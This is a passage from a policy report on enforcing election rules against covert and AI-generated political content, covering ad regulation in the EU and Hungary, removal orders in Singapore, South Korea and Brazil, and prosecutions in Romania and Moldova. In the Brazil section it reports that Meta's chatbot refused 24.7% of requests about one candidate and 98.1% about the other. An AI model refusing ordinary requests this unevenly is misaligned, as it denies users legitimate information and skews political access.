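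Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that Meta earned about $330,000 from the agency's ads in the EU after the EU sanctions, including $138,000 after the US sanctions. They had no prices for those years, so they applied the 2022 average of $3.22 per thousand accounts reached. Their margin of error, only a few thousand dollars, is too narrow because it assumes that prices stayed the same. Their searches also missed some ads, so the true figure could well be higher. At that rate, an ad could reach a million accounts for about $3,200, which is too small a payment for a bank to question.

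The files also show that enforcement sometimes worked. According to notes from a staff meeting in June 2024, political advertising on Facebook was completely disabled in Germany, while "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. The staff discussed posting cat videos and working out how much politics they could add without Meta noticing. The researchers know of no formal ban in those countries at the time, so the staff were probably describing a rise in rejections. The notes suggest that better screening forced the agency to dilute its message. Inside evidence of this kind is missing for most sanctions.

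### What Regulation 2024/900 requires

The European Union tried to make these checks compulsory with Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each political ad must name its sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls the sponsor. An attached notice must name the payer, if it isn't the sponsor, and state the amount paid and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. Anyone selling political advertising services must keep these records for seven years.

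The requirement to name the controlling entity targets shell companies. If the company in B owned a subsidiary in an EU country, the ad would have to name both. However, the publisher has to guarantee only that the information about the sponsor and its owner is complete, while other items, such as the price and the number of views, must also be accurate. The publisher must have "manifestly erroneous" declarations corrected, and it must stop running the ad if it learns of an error that can't be fixed. A name like "Ascfaqwscf" should count as manifestly erroneous, but an invented name like "Evelyn Anderson" might not. The ban on most non-EU sponsors in the three months before a vote also relies on the sponsor's own declaration. Banks have to check their customers more thoroughly, as the Austrian bank did with the AfD poster money.

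Each member state sets its own penalties, up to 6% of the annual income, budget or worldwide turnover of the sponsor or the service provider. That maximum is billions of dollars for Meta but close to nothing for a shell company with no income, unless the authorities can penalize its owner.

### Why Meta and Google stopped selling political ads

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU before the regulation applied, and Meta stopped on 6 October 2025. Both companies said the rules would be too difficult to comply with. Meta said its alternative was to offer "an advertising product which doesn't work for advertisers or users" without knowing whether regulators would accept it, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026).

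Meta had some reason to worry. Under the regulation, publishers must consider seven features of a message, including its audience and objective, to decide whether it is political, and reasonable people will often disagree about the result. But a ban does not avoid this problem, because the platform still has to recognize political ads to reject them. A ban may even make this harder, because it removes the honest advertisers who used to identify themselves and leaves only those who don't.

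The ban also ended Meta's identity check for political advertisers. Any political ad that gets through now runs as an ordinary commercial ad, with a payer's name that Meta may not have checked.

### Hungary's election as a test

Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 was the first major test of these bans. Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, was behind in the polls and had relied on online ads more than any other party in the EU. Krekó and Molnár of Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, report in *The Houdini Ads* that political advertisers in Hungary spent 4.1 billion forints (about €10.6 million) on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, and that the government and its allies paid for 87% of it.

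After the ban, most of the large advertisers disappeared from the ad libraries, but some of Fidesz's allies kept advertising. The National Resistance Movement, an activist group close to the party, ran 94 ads for nine AI-generated videos between October and mid-February. One was a deepfake of the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, in a straitjacket. Meta eventually classed 89 of the ads as political, but by then the group had spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000) on them. The four most popular videos had 28, 17, 10 and 10 million views. Similar videos that nobody advertised had between 14,000 and 57,000 views, which is strong evidence that the views came from the advertising. The group may have advertised its best videos, but that could hardly explain a difference of several hundred times.

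Some candidates advertised without an intermediary. Fourteen Fidesz candidates ran 181 ads on Facebook between 1 and 25 January, according to the official international election observers in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026). Meta removed 19 as political. Lakmusz, an independent Hungarian fact-checking site, counted the remaining 162 as successful in *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026).

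Other advertisers hid behind new names. On 30 March somebody created a Facebook profile called Spingler Károly, with a photograph of a Russian businessman, and soon ran at least 34 ads supporting the Hungarian government. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), by the Berlin-based civil liberties group Liberties, reports that the ads cost about €5,000 and that at least 6.8 million users saw them. Hungary has fewer than 10 million people, so that total probably counts many of them more than once. Meta removed many of the ads, but this did not reveal who had paid for them. The photograph is not evidence of a Russian sponsor, since anyone could have copied it.

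The most detailed audit, in *The Enforcement Gap* by Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, followed a page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures"). The page ran 121 ads for five AI-generated videos in the last 50 days before the election. Meta classed every ad as political and usually acted within a day. But in 96% of the cases observed, the operators put the same content back the day an ad ended or the day after. They also ran copies at the same time, at one point 17 of a single video, so removing one left the others running.

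The seized Doppelganger domains also came back within a day. Meta could have banned the page, but the operators could have replaced that too, and they did move a campaign to a page created overnight. Blocking the videos would probably have worked better. Researchers used freely available software to match the Social Design Agency's altered cartoons, and Meta could do the same to find copies of videos it has already rejected.

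The audits can be compared only roughly, because they measured different things:

| Audit | Undeclared ads examined | Share the platform caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Le Pochat and colleagues | Facebook ads worldwide, 2020–21 | Under 40% |
| *No Embargo In Sight* | Political ads in 16 EU countries, early 2024 | Under 5% |
| *No Embargo In Sight* | 3,826 pro-Russian ads, 2023–24 | Under 20% |
| Krekó and Molnár | 94 ads by the National Resistance Movement, 2025–26 | 95%, often late |
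| ODIHR and Lakmusz | 181 ads by Fidesz candidates, January 2026 | 10% |
| Voltsichina and colleagues | 121 ads by Kutyakalandok, 2026 | 100%, usually within a day |
| Voltsichina and colleagues | 15 ads reported to Google, 2026 | 0% |

The high figures for 2026 come from pages that journalists and researchers were already watching, so they do not show that Meta now catches most undeclared ads. Google removed none of the 15 ads that Political Capital reported, although Meta had already taken down nearly identical material.

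At least one foreign operation also seems to have bought ads during the campaign. The European Digital Media Observatory's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026) describes three fake news sites that researchers linked to Storm-1516. Facebook ads for articles on two of them reached about 100,000 users. One article made a pedophilia accusation against a priest who had criticized Orbán. The ads ran in the three months before the election, when the regulation barred almost all Russian sponsors. But Hungary still had no working authority to enforce it, so sponsors faced no realistic risk of a fine.

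### Did the money stop or move?

On one view, the withdrawal closed off a way of using money to win votes. Lakmusz's journalists think the withdrawal was positive overall because it disrupted Fidesz's advertising, according to UTS. In March, a Polish research team argued that Orbán had lost his online advantage to Magyar after the ads stopped, according to Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026). Magyar's party, Tisza, won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, but this is weak evidence of the ban's effect because Tisza was already well ahead in the polls.

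Liberties takes the opposite view, that paid influence moved where it was harder to see. Its evidence includes undeclared ads, pages disguised as local news, ads falsely presented as coming from small opposition parties, and payments to small influencers on TikTok. Pro-government groups also ran more than 4,000 ads to recruit members for their online networks, and these ads may have doubled as campaign ads.

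The spending figures support the first view, at least for Fidesz. Before the ban, the government and its allies spent roughly 400 million forints a month on these ads. The National Resistance Movement spent at least 73 million between early October and late March, or about 13 million a month. To match the earlier level, undeclared spending by all the government's allies would have had to be about 30 times that, in a period when a governing party would normally spend more. Some spending certainly went unseen, because Political Capital's *The government dominated social media advertising in Hungary again in 2025* had no usable data from either company after September. But hiding that much would have been difficult, and EDMO found a clear fall in the volume of ads.

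Fidesz did not necessarily spend less on the campaign as a whole. Hungary abolished its limit on campaign spending in June 2025 and barely regulates campaigning by outside groups, so the money could have gone into billboards or influencers without appearing in any public record, though nobody has shown how much did.

The second view fits a hidden foreign sponsor better, although there was less to move. Doppelganger had never declared its ads, so the ban took away nothing it was using. But the ban changed the evidence available to everyone else. Google does not list ads that break its ban, so outsiders cannot tell how many ran on YouTube. The regulation requires a publisher that removes a political ad to keep the information about the ad's sponsor available, but it is unclear how that applies to a company that says it sells no political ads and never collected the information.

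Payments to influencers are the hardest to check. Under the regulation, an influencer who is paid to praise a candidate has to record who paid. But an agency can pay the influencer directly, without the platform handling the money, as happened with TikTok influencers in Romania in 2024. Liberties proposes a public register of paid influencer posts. That would help with influencers who follow the rules, but like the ad libraries, it would depend on somebody declaring the payment.

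## Orders to remove, block or label unpaid AI posts

Someone who posts a video for free does not have to declare who they are. If the freelancer in A uploads the deepfake to an ordinary account and viewers in D share it, no ad library lists it and no advertising payment links it to the company in B. But D's authorities can still see the video and order the platform in C to take it down.

They turn to the platform because, unlike the freelancer, it has money and users in D to lose. Brazil used this leverage against X in 2024, after the company refused to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office. A Supreme Court judge had the whole platform blocked from 30 August and froze money belonging to X and to Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies. X returned on 8 October, after paying its fines, blocking the accounts and appointing a legal representative.

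### From detection to compliance

A removal order usually goes through five steps:

1. Somebody notices the post. This may be a candidate, a voter or an official who monitors social media.
2. An official or judge decides whether the post breaks the law.
3. The authority sends the platform the post's address and a deadline.
4. The platform deletes, hides or labels the post, or refuses.
5. The authority checks the result, looks for copies and may impose a penalty.

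None of these steps requires the authority to know who made the video. A removal order depends on neither attribution nor reach, the two terms in the formula that kept the foreign maker's expected penalty low. But the maker loses only the post, and anyone who saved a copy can upload it again.

The platform can comply by deleting the post for everyone or by hiding it from users in one country (geo-blocking). In April 2024, X geo-blocked videos of a stabbing in a Sydney church for users in Australia. Australians could still watch them through a VPN, so the country's online safety regulator sought worldwide removal. A federal judge refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, partly because Australia would have been deciding what people in other countries could see. By contrast, the EU's top court held in 2019, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, that EU law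 does not prevent national courts from ordering worldwide removal.

Geo-blocking is usually enough for an election, because most voters are in one country. It also avoids a conflict with the law in country C, where the same video may be legal.

### Singapore: foreigners and deepfakes

Singapore's 2024 deepfake law applies from the day the government formally calls an election until the polls close. It bans digitally made or altered online election advertising that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not. "Advertising" includes unpaid posts. The ban covers flattering content as well as attacks, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. A candidate who complains must declare that the depiction is false, and can face a fine or lose their seat for lying. A platform that ignores an order risks a fine of up to S$1 million.

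A separate rule in Singapore bars foreigners from publishing any online election advertising, whether or not it is true. Eight days before the May 2025 general election, officials used this rule to order Meta to block users in Singapore from seeing posts by three people, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Joint MHA-ELD Statement on Takedown of Foreign Online Election Advertising* (2025). The national treasurer of PAS, a Malaysian Islamist party, had supported a candidate. Zulfikar bin Mohamad Shariff, an Australian who had given up his Singapore citizenship, had accused several Malay-Muslim members of parliament of failing their community. A PAS youth leader had reposted Zulfikar's comments. The ministry did not say that AI had played any part.

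The freelancer's deepfake would break both rules. To use the rule on foreigners, officials would have to show that the poster was foreign. That was easy with two Malaysian politicians and a well-known former citizen, but it would be hard with an anonymous account. The deepfake rule would only require officials to show that the scene was fake.

Singapore also has a 2021 foreign-interference law that applies whether or not an election is under way. In July 2024 the government used it to make five platforms hide 95 accounts that it linked to the exiled Chinese businessman Guo Wengui. If a website has nothing in Singapore that the government can penalise, the government can have internet providers block it. It used a separate law, on online falsehoods, to block East Asia Forum, an Australian academic site. The ministry responsible for digital policy ordered the block two days after the site was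 ordered to correct an article about Singapore's prime minister (MDDI, 2025).

### South Korea: thousands of requests and two complaints

South Korea has used its 90-day deepfake ban far more often. The National Election Commission requested the deletion of 388 deepfakes during the 2024 general election and 10,510 during the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*. By late May 2026, a week before that year's local elections, it had requested another 10,319 deletions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. The ban was only weeks old when the 2024 campaign began, and the commission has since improved its monitoring, so the 27-fold increase in requests from 2024 to 2025 is not a reliable measure of how much more common deepfakes became.

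Few of these posts led to a criminal case. On the eve of the 2024 vote, the commission had made 384 deletion requests and two compliance requests over deepfakes, and issued one warning, according to Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) reports that the commission made its first complaint to the police under the deepfake rules in February 2026. The complaint concerned Park Seong-jin, a would-be mayoral candidate in Ulsan, who had posted a fake news report that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead his district. By 20 May the commission had filed two complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings, compared with 8,832 deletion requests.

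That is one complaint for every 4,416 requests. The commission files complaints only in intentional or malicious cases, so the ratio doesn't mean that thousands of serious offenders escaped. Police also make arrests without the commission. By the day of the vote, they had caught 4,191 people for election offences of all kinds and referred 265 of them for prosecution, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. The figures don't show how many of those cases involved AI, or how many deleted posts came from abroad.

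The best data on compliance covers illegal online election posts of every kind from 2022 to 2025. Jung Heeyong, an opposition legislator, obtained it from the commission, and Asia Business Daily published it in *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*. Domestic platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, while foreign platforms took 13.6. If D's platform took 13.6 days, it would remove the freelancer's deepfake four or five days after the election. A few very slow cases may have raised the average, so the typical post could have come down sooner.

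Of 251,379 posts, 11,105 were still online. The article gives the share not deleted as 10.3% for X, 9.5% for Facebook and Instagram, and 7% for YouTube, but its own counts work out to 11.8%, 10.5% and 8.1%. For news sites, Korean portals and TikTok combined, they work out to less than 1%. The gap between these two groups suggests that a platform's exposure to Korean law makes a large difference to removal. But 70% of the posts broke rules on publishing opinion polls, and a company abroad may feel less urgency about removing those than about removing a deepfake.

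### Brazil: the October 2026 election

Brazil's electoral courts write many of the campaign rules they enforce. For the 2026 general election, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) required labels on AI campaign content, including the name of the technology used. It also banned new AI content showing a candidate or other public figure, even if labeled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), platforms must remove violating content immediately, without waiting for a court order, and may be liable if they don't. Once a court orders a post removed, platforms that know of the order must also remove substantially equivalent copies.

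The rule on copies addresses the kind of re-uploading that got around Meta's ad removals in Hungary. It builds on a 2022 measure that gave platforms up to two hours to remove reposts of content the court had already found false, or as little as one hour on the eve of the vote (Peduzzi, 2022). For 2026, the court also required compliance plans from platforms with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, under TSE's *Portaria nº 463 de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026).

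By 21 October, four days before the presidential runoff, the TSE had registered 804 technology-related actions in the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). Many concerned matters other than AI content, such as campaigns' use of WhatsApp. A study described in Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026) found 403 decisions about deepfakes since 2020.

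The most informative case is against Meta. The coalition supporting President Lula's re-election accused the company of restricting its posts and favoring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. During the campaign the TSE gave Meta 17 orders, several of them about AI content and fake accounts. In TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, the court later reviewed the results:

- Meta checked the labels on 1,204 posts, as ordered.
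- It finished investigating 255 suspected fake profiles, but after the deadline.
- It did not prove that it had fixed its system for labeling AI content.
- It did not report within 48 hours on what it had done.
- Before corrections, its chatbot refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other.

On 10 November the judges unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million, or R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six. They did not find that Meta had meant to favor anyone, because the fast procedure gave them no way to establish intent. Richter (2026) reports in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* that Meta called the accusation of bias false and that the court will continue to investigate it. Meta earns R$7.5 million worldwide in less than ten minutes, so the fine matters mainly as a warning that the court could go further,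 as another Brazilian court did with X.

The case also shows that compliance can be hard to verify. A court can easily check whether a post has been removed, but only Meta could say whether its labeling system worked. The judges complained that some of Meta's answers were in a foreign language, gave only aggregate data or consisted of generic statements.

### The European Union: duties without a deadline for each post

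The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their design and use could harm elections, take reasonable measures against those risks and pay for an independent audit. These duties have applied to the first group of large platforms since August 2023, and the maximum fine for violating them is 6% of worldwide turnover. Labeling deepfakes is one of the measures the Act suggests. National authorities can order the removal of illegal posts, but the Act doesn't make deepfakes illegal or set a deadline in hours for removal.

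This approach could suit networks of accounts better than single-post orders do, because a platform has to consider why its systems recommend those accounts. But it is slow. The European Commission opened a case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election only after a court had annulled the first round. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, the ad library and researchers' access to data.

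The AI Act's labeling duties are too recent to judge. They became enforceable in August 2026, except for marking by older AI systems, which followed on 2 December. They also don't require platforms to show users the machine-readable mark that an AI tool puts in a file, so voters won't see the mark if the platform ignores it.

| System | Who acts on a post | Known use | Speed and compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
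| Singapore | Election officials | Posts by three foreigners, 2025 | A foreign site blocked two days after a correction order |
| South Korea | National Election Commission | 10,510 deepfake deletion requests, 2025 | 13.6 days on average on foreign platforms, for all illegal election posts |
| Brazil | Electoral courts and the platforms themselves | 804 technology-related actions in the 2026 presidential race | Meta carried out many of 17 orders late or only in part |
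| EU | Mainly the platforms, under the Commission's supervision | No comparable count | No fixed deadline for a post |

### Why American states cannot copy these systems

California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove reported content within 72 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. It failed because it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that bars treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and overrides state laws that impose liability on that basis. Judge Mendez said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos".

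Mendez relied only on Section 230 and did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, the problem with its companion law, AB 2839. Courthouse News reported that he considered the whole statute preempted and thought no part could survive on its own. By that reasoning, a state law that only required platforms to label deepfakes would probably fail too. His ruling applied only to X and Rumble, a video platform, but any other platform could raise the same defense. California appealed, and *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* defends the ruling before a federal appeals court.

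Section 230 would not stop Congress from passing a removal rule, because Congress can change federal law. It passed such a rule for intimate images in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove those published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. An election rule would be much harder to defend under the First Amendment, because it would restrict political speech.

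### Whether platforms detect and label AI content

Platforms can label posts without an order, and most large ones have promised to. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* tested this by uploading a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, a tamper-evident record of how it was made. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. One video is too few to estimate a failure rate, but this should have been an easy case because the credentials identified the video as AI-generated.

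Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger test that year. Its staff published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled only about 30%. The test used content from well-known AI tools. Platforms would probably label an even smaller share of posts from a foreign operation that runs an open-weight model and removes any marking.

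Even specialists struggle to tell whether content was made with AI when the file carries no mark showing it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 fact checks by the British charity Full Fact in which AI was a suspected cause. The fact-checkers said unequivocally that AI was involved in only 33, and were almost certain in another 13. Full Fact's main task was to establish whether the claims were false, so it did not always need to determine whether AI was used. But under a law that covers only AI content, the answer determines whether the law applies. Singapore's law largely avoids the problem by covering any digital alteration.

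Labeling only some AI posts may also mislead people. In a 2020 experiment, Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-check warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning. If the same applies to AI labels, a platform that labels 30% of deepfakes could make the other 70% more convincing.

### What account locations revealed

A label can also describe the account instead of the content. In November 2025, X began showing the country or region where it believes each account is based. Users quickly found that several popular accounts posing as patriotic Americans were based elsewhere. One of them, MAGANationX, had nearly 400,000 followers, and X placed it in Eastern Europe outside the EU.

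This exposed in a weekend what might have taken an outside researcher months to prove, and it cost X little because it already had the data. However, an account's location does not show who sponsors it. Somebody in Nigeria who pretends to be an American conservative may be working for a government or just want a share of X's advertising revenue. A VPN can also disguise the location, and X acknowledged that some of its information was wrong, especially for older accounts.

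The label is therefore too weak as evidence for a prosecution, but it may be good enough for a voter deciding whether to trust someone who claims to be a neighbor. In Singapore, it could also give officials a reason to investigate whether an account broke the rule on foreigners.

### The free-speech objection

Critics of fast removal orders argue that they suppress lawful speech. A platform can be fined for leaving up an illegal post but usually risks only annoying a user if it takes down a legal one, and a short deadline gives it more reason to remove posts when in doubt. Critics also fear that the orders favor incumbents, since the officials who issue them may owe their jobs to the government.

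Automated screening can flag more legal posts than illegal ones. Suppose a million election posts include 1,000 illegal deepfakes, and a detector catches 90% of the deepfakes but wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It would flag 900 illegal posts and 9,990 legal ones. Human reviewers could separate them, but would struggle to do so in an hour or two.

How often this happens under election rules is unknown, because none of the four systems seems to publish an error rate. The closest evidence is a 2024 study of general moderation by the Future of Free Speech, a research center at Vanderbilt University. It examined comments that had disappeared from Facebook and YouTube pages in France, Germany and Sweden, and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them, depending on the country and platform, had been legal. But platforms and page owners may delete legal comments for other reasons, such as to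 remove spam, so the study cannot show how many disappeared because of the law.

The clearest restrictions on harmless speech come from rules that work as intended. In May 2026 an AI image circulated in South Korea showing a man carrying shopping through a market who, from behind, resembled the candidate Cho Kuk. South Korea's 90-day ban covers realistic campaign images like this even when they flatter the candidate and are labeled. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask why they interfere with posts made "out of fan support". Legislators had first leaned toward allowing labeled content, but chose a ban after one argued that fake videos were too hard to define.

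The concern about incumbents is greatest in Singapore, where the same party has governed since 1959 and ministers can order corrections to articles about their own government. The Ministry of Home Affairs said the three foreigners' posts interfered in domestic politics and appealed to race and religion, but did not claim they were false. *Bluman* shows that the case for keeping foreigners out of a campaign does not depend on falsehood, but the American ban covers money and does not apply to unpaid opinions.

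Brazil's record is more mixed. The fine against Meta might look like favoritism toward the sitting president, whose coalition brought the case, but the coalition was complaining that Meta had restricted its own posts. The judges who voted for the fine also included two whom Flávio Bolsonaro's father had appointed to the Supreme Court, and the court refused to find that Meta had deliberately favored Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign. In August 2026, TSE judges ordered one AI post removed but declined to require automatic blocking of similar ones, because that could have caught legitimate criticism.

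Under Brazil's rules, a platform that removes some kinds of illegal content on its own initiative must explain why and allow an appeal, and the author can ask a court to restore the post. Courts may order the removal of an entire profile only if it is fake or automated and repeatedly breaks certain rules, and the owner must have a chance to respond. The public can search the electoral court's rulings on election disinformation in a repository that TSE (2026) announced in July. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court expanded protection for spontaneous political expression in universities and other settings, to avoid the censorship seen in earlier elections.

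If manipulation is too hard for a complainant to prove, a judge may shift the burden of proof to the person who posted the content, requiring them to show how they used AI and that the information is true. Artigo 19 (2026), a Brazilian free-speech group, warned of the risks of this shift. An anonymous operator abroad will not reply, so the burden will fall mostly on Brazilians who defend themselves. A voter who shared a genuine recording may be unable to prove where it came from.

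Appeals also need to be as fast as removals. If a platform takes down a genuine video two days before the vote and a court restores it a week later, the decision comes too late to help the author. Authorities could reduce this risk by reserving the shortest deadlines for content that is demonstrably false and likely to matter, such as a fake withdrawal by a candidate or a false polling date. Much AI content would not qualify. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of their 112 examples had little or no potential to cause specific harm, 24 of them because too few people believed them.

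## Acting against the candidate or local network that benefits: Romania and Moldova

A removal order takes down a post but leaves the election result in place. A state can also act against people in its own country who gain from hidden support. A court can annul the vote, election officials can exclude a candidate or party, and prosecutors can charge those who passed on the money. Country D can do all of this without catching the freelancer in A or finding the owner of the company in B. Romania annulled a presidential election in 2024, and Moldova has banned parties and jailed local organizers since 2023.

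### Romania's annulled first round

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had placed well behind, came first in Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. Elena Lasconi finished second, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Georgescu had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing.

The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, the president published intelligence notes about the campaign. On 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election, two days before the runoff and after Romanians abroad had begun voting. Dobrescu (2025) explains that the court acted on its own initiative, not in response to a candidate's complaint.

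The notes described a promotion campaign that often left out the candidate's name. SRI (2024), a note from the domestic intelligence service, reported that influencers posted apparently neutral messages with hashtags associated with Georgescu, and that some deliberately did not mark them as paid. A note from the Interior Ministry, MAI, counted about 130 TikTok accounts that used hashtags such as #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"). Their videos followed a script about the qualities a candidate should have, and some drew up to 500,000 views. The services also alleged that 25,000 coordinated accounts had taken part in a €1 million operation, according to BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024). (BROD is a Bulgarian-Romanian research group on digital media.)

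### Who paid for the promotion

The tax authority soon confirmed that several influencers had received money to support Georgescu, as Romania Insider's *Romanian tax authorities investigating far-right politician Călin Georgescu and influencers* (2024) reported. The payments make his declaration that he spent nothing look implausible, but they don't prove that he lied, because other people may have paid the influencers without telling him.

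The best-known alleged payer is Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who owns an IT company. According to the intelligence notes, he spent around €1 million promoting Georgescu on TikTok (OSW, *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election*, 2024). VSquare reported that prosecutors later accused Georgescu's main supporter of buying votes. No verdict seems to have followed. To win, prosecutors would have to show that the money was meant to buy votes, which is harder than showing that it reached people who praised a candidate.

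Two weeks after the annulment, the investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one TikTok campaign to a second payer, the National Liberal Party (PNL), which belonged to the governing coalition and had its own presidential candidate. The campaign had 2.4 million views, and some influencers wrote Georgescu's name in the comments, according to Euronews (2024).

BROD (2025) reports that the PNL's agency, Kensington Communication, admitted funding the campaign on the party's behalf. The agency denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. According to Spotmedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, it said somebody had changed its hashtag on FameUp, a platform for hiring influencers, to the one about "balance and verticality".

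The same hashtag appears in the intelligence notes. Part of what looked like a covert foreign operation was therefore probably a campaign that a Romanian governing party had paid for. The party may have wanted to help Georgescu to weaken another rival, or somebody may have hijacked its campaign. The public evidence does not show which.

TikTok found and removed a network that had posted comments in favor of Georgescu and the far-right party AUR, according to BGNES's *Tik Tok admitted to a massive campaign in favour of Georgescu*. A seller of fake engagement ran it, but the description of the network does not identify the seller's customer.

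The evidence about Russia is weaker. OSW writes that the notes suggested a "state actor" was involved but did not name Russia. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) found coordination on Telegram and TikTok but said assessing Russia's role would need a different analysis. In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general described a long Russian campaign of online manipulation against the country. No court has yet found that Russia paid for Georgescu's promotion.

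### Prosecutions and the TikTok case

In March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the repeat election, and the Constitutional Court upheld the decision. George Simion, the AUR's leader, won the first round with 41% of the vote, but Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the runoff in May. The rerun can't show how the TikTok campaign had affected the original vote, because the candidates had changed and many voters were angry about the annulment.

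Prosecutors named Georgescu as a suspect in February 2025 over several alleged offenses, including false statements about his campaign funding, but the trials that have begun concern other matters. Since September 2026, Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others have been on trial over an alleged plan to turn protests violent after the annulment, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). In November, officers brought Georgescu from custody to a separate trial for fascist propaganda, according to Ciobanu's *Călin Georgescu, în boxa acuzaților în procesul de propagandă legionară* (2026). Convictions in these cases would do little to show whether hidden money distorted the 2024 vote.

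The European Commission's case against TikTok could reveal more. It opened in December 2024 and examines whether the company did enough to reduce the risk of election interference. Almost 22 months later, the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). A spokesman said that elections elsewhere in Europe could provide more evidence. The Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026, but it concerns the "rabbit hole" effect of TikTok's recommendations, not the Romanian election (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

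### Ilan Shor's network in Moldova

In Moldova there has never been much doubt that the sponsor is Ilan Shor, a businessman and former member of parliament who fled in 2019 and later settled in Moscow. In 2023 a Moldovan court sentenced him in his absence to 15 years in prison for his part in the theft of about $1 billion from three banks. The United States and the EU have sanctioned him.

Shor's money reached Moldova both as cash and electronically. In April 2024, customs officers at Chișinău airport found more than $1 million on passengers returning from a political congress he had held in Moscow. Many were carrying just under the €10,000 declaration threshold. The national police chief said that in September and October, Shor's network sent about $39 million to more than 138,000 people, an average of about $280 each, through Promsvyazbank, a Russian state bank under sanctions.

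On 20 October Moldovans voted in a presidential election and a referendum on whether to put EU membership in the constitution. The network campaigned against membership and President Maia Sandu. The referendum passed by about 10,500 votes, so it would have failed if some 5,300 people had voted no instead of yes. Sandu won the runoff two weeks later. We can't tell how many votes the money changed, because some recipients were activists, some would have voted no anyway, and others probably took the money and voted as they liked.

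Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, an undercover BBC reporter joined a network with links to Shor that offered 3,000 lei a month (about $170) for posting on TikTok and Facebook. Six days before the vote, police searched about 250 places and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. Sandu's party kept its majority.

A June 2026 investigation by Novaya Gazeta Europe reported evidence that some of Shor's own money came from companies connected with the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich, according to *Как Илан Шор стал незаменимым человеком для Кремля* (Шоларь, 2026). No court appears to have tested this finding.

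### What happened to the people who handled the money

Moldova has convicted more intermediaries than any other country covered so far, but the sentences vary widely:

| Defendant | Conduct | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alexandr Nesterovschi, member of parliament | Recruited a leader for a party that Shor would secretly fund | 12 years |
| Evghenia Guțul, governor of the Gagauzia region | Channeled Russian money to Shor's party | 7 years |
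| Head of the party's Telenești branch | Helped it accept money from an organized criminal group in 2022 | 4 years, 2 of them suspended |
| Elena Bozbei, secretary at the Șansă party | Helped with illegal party financing in 2023 | 3 years, suspended |
| Raisa Surdu and two accomplices | Electoral corruption | Suspended sentences |

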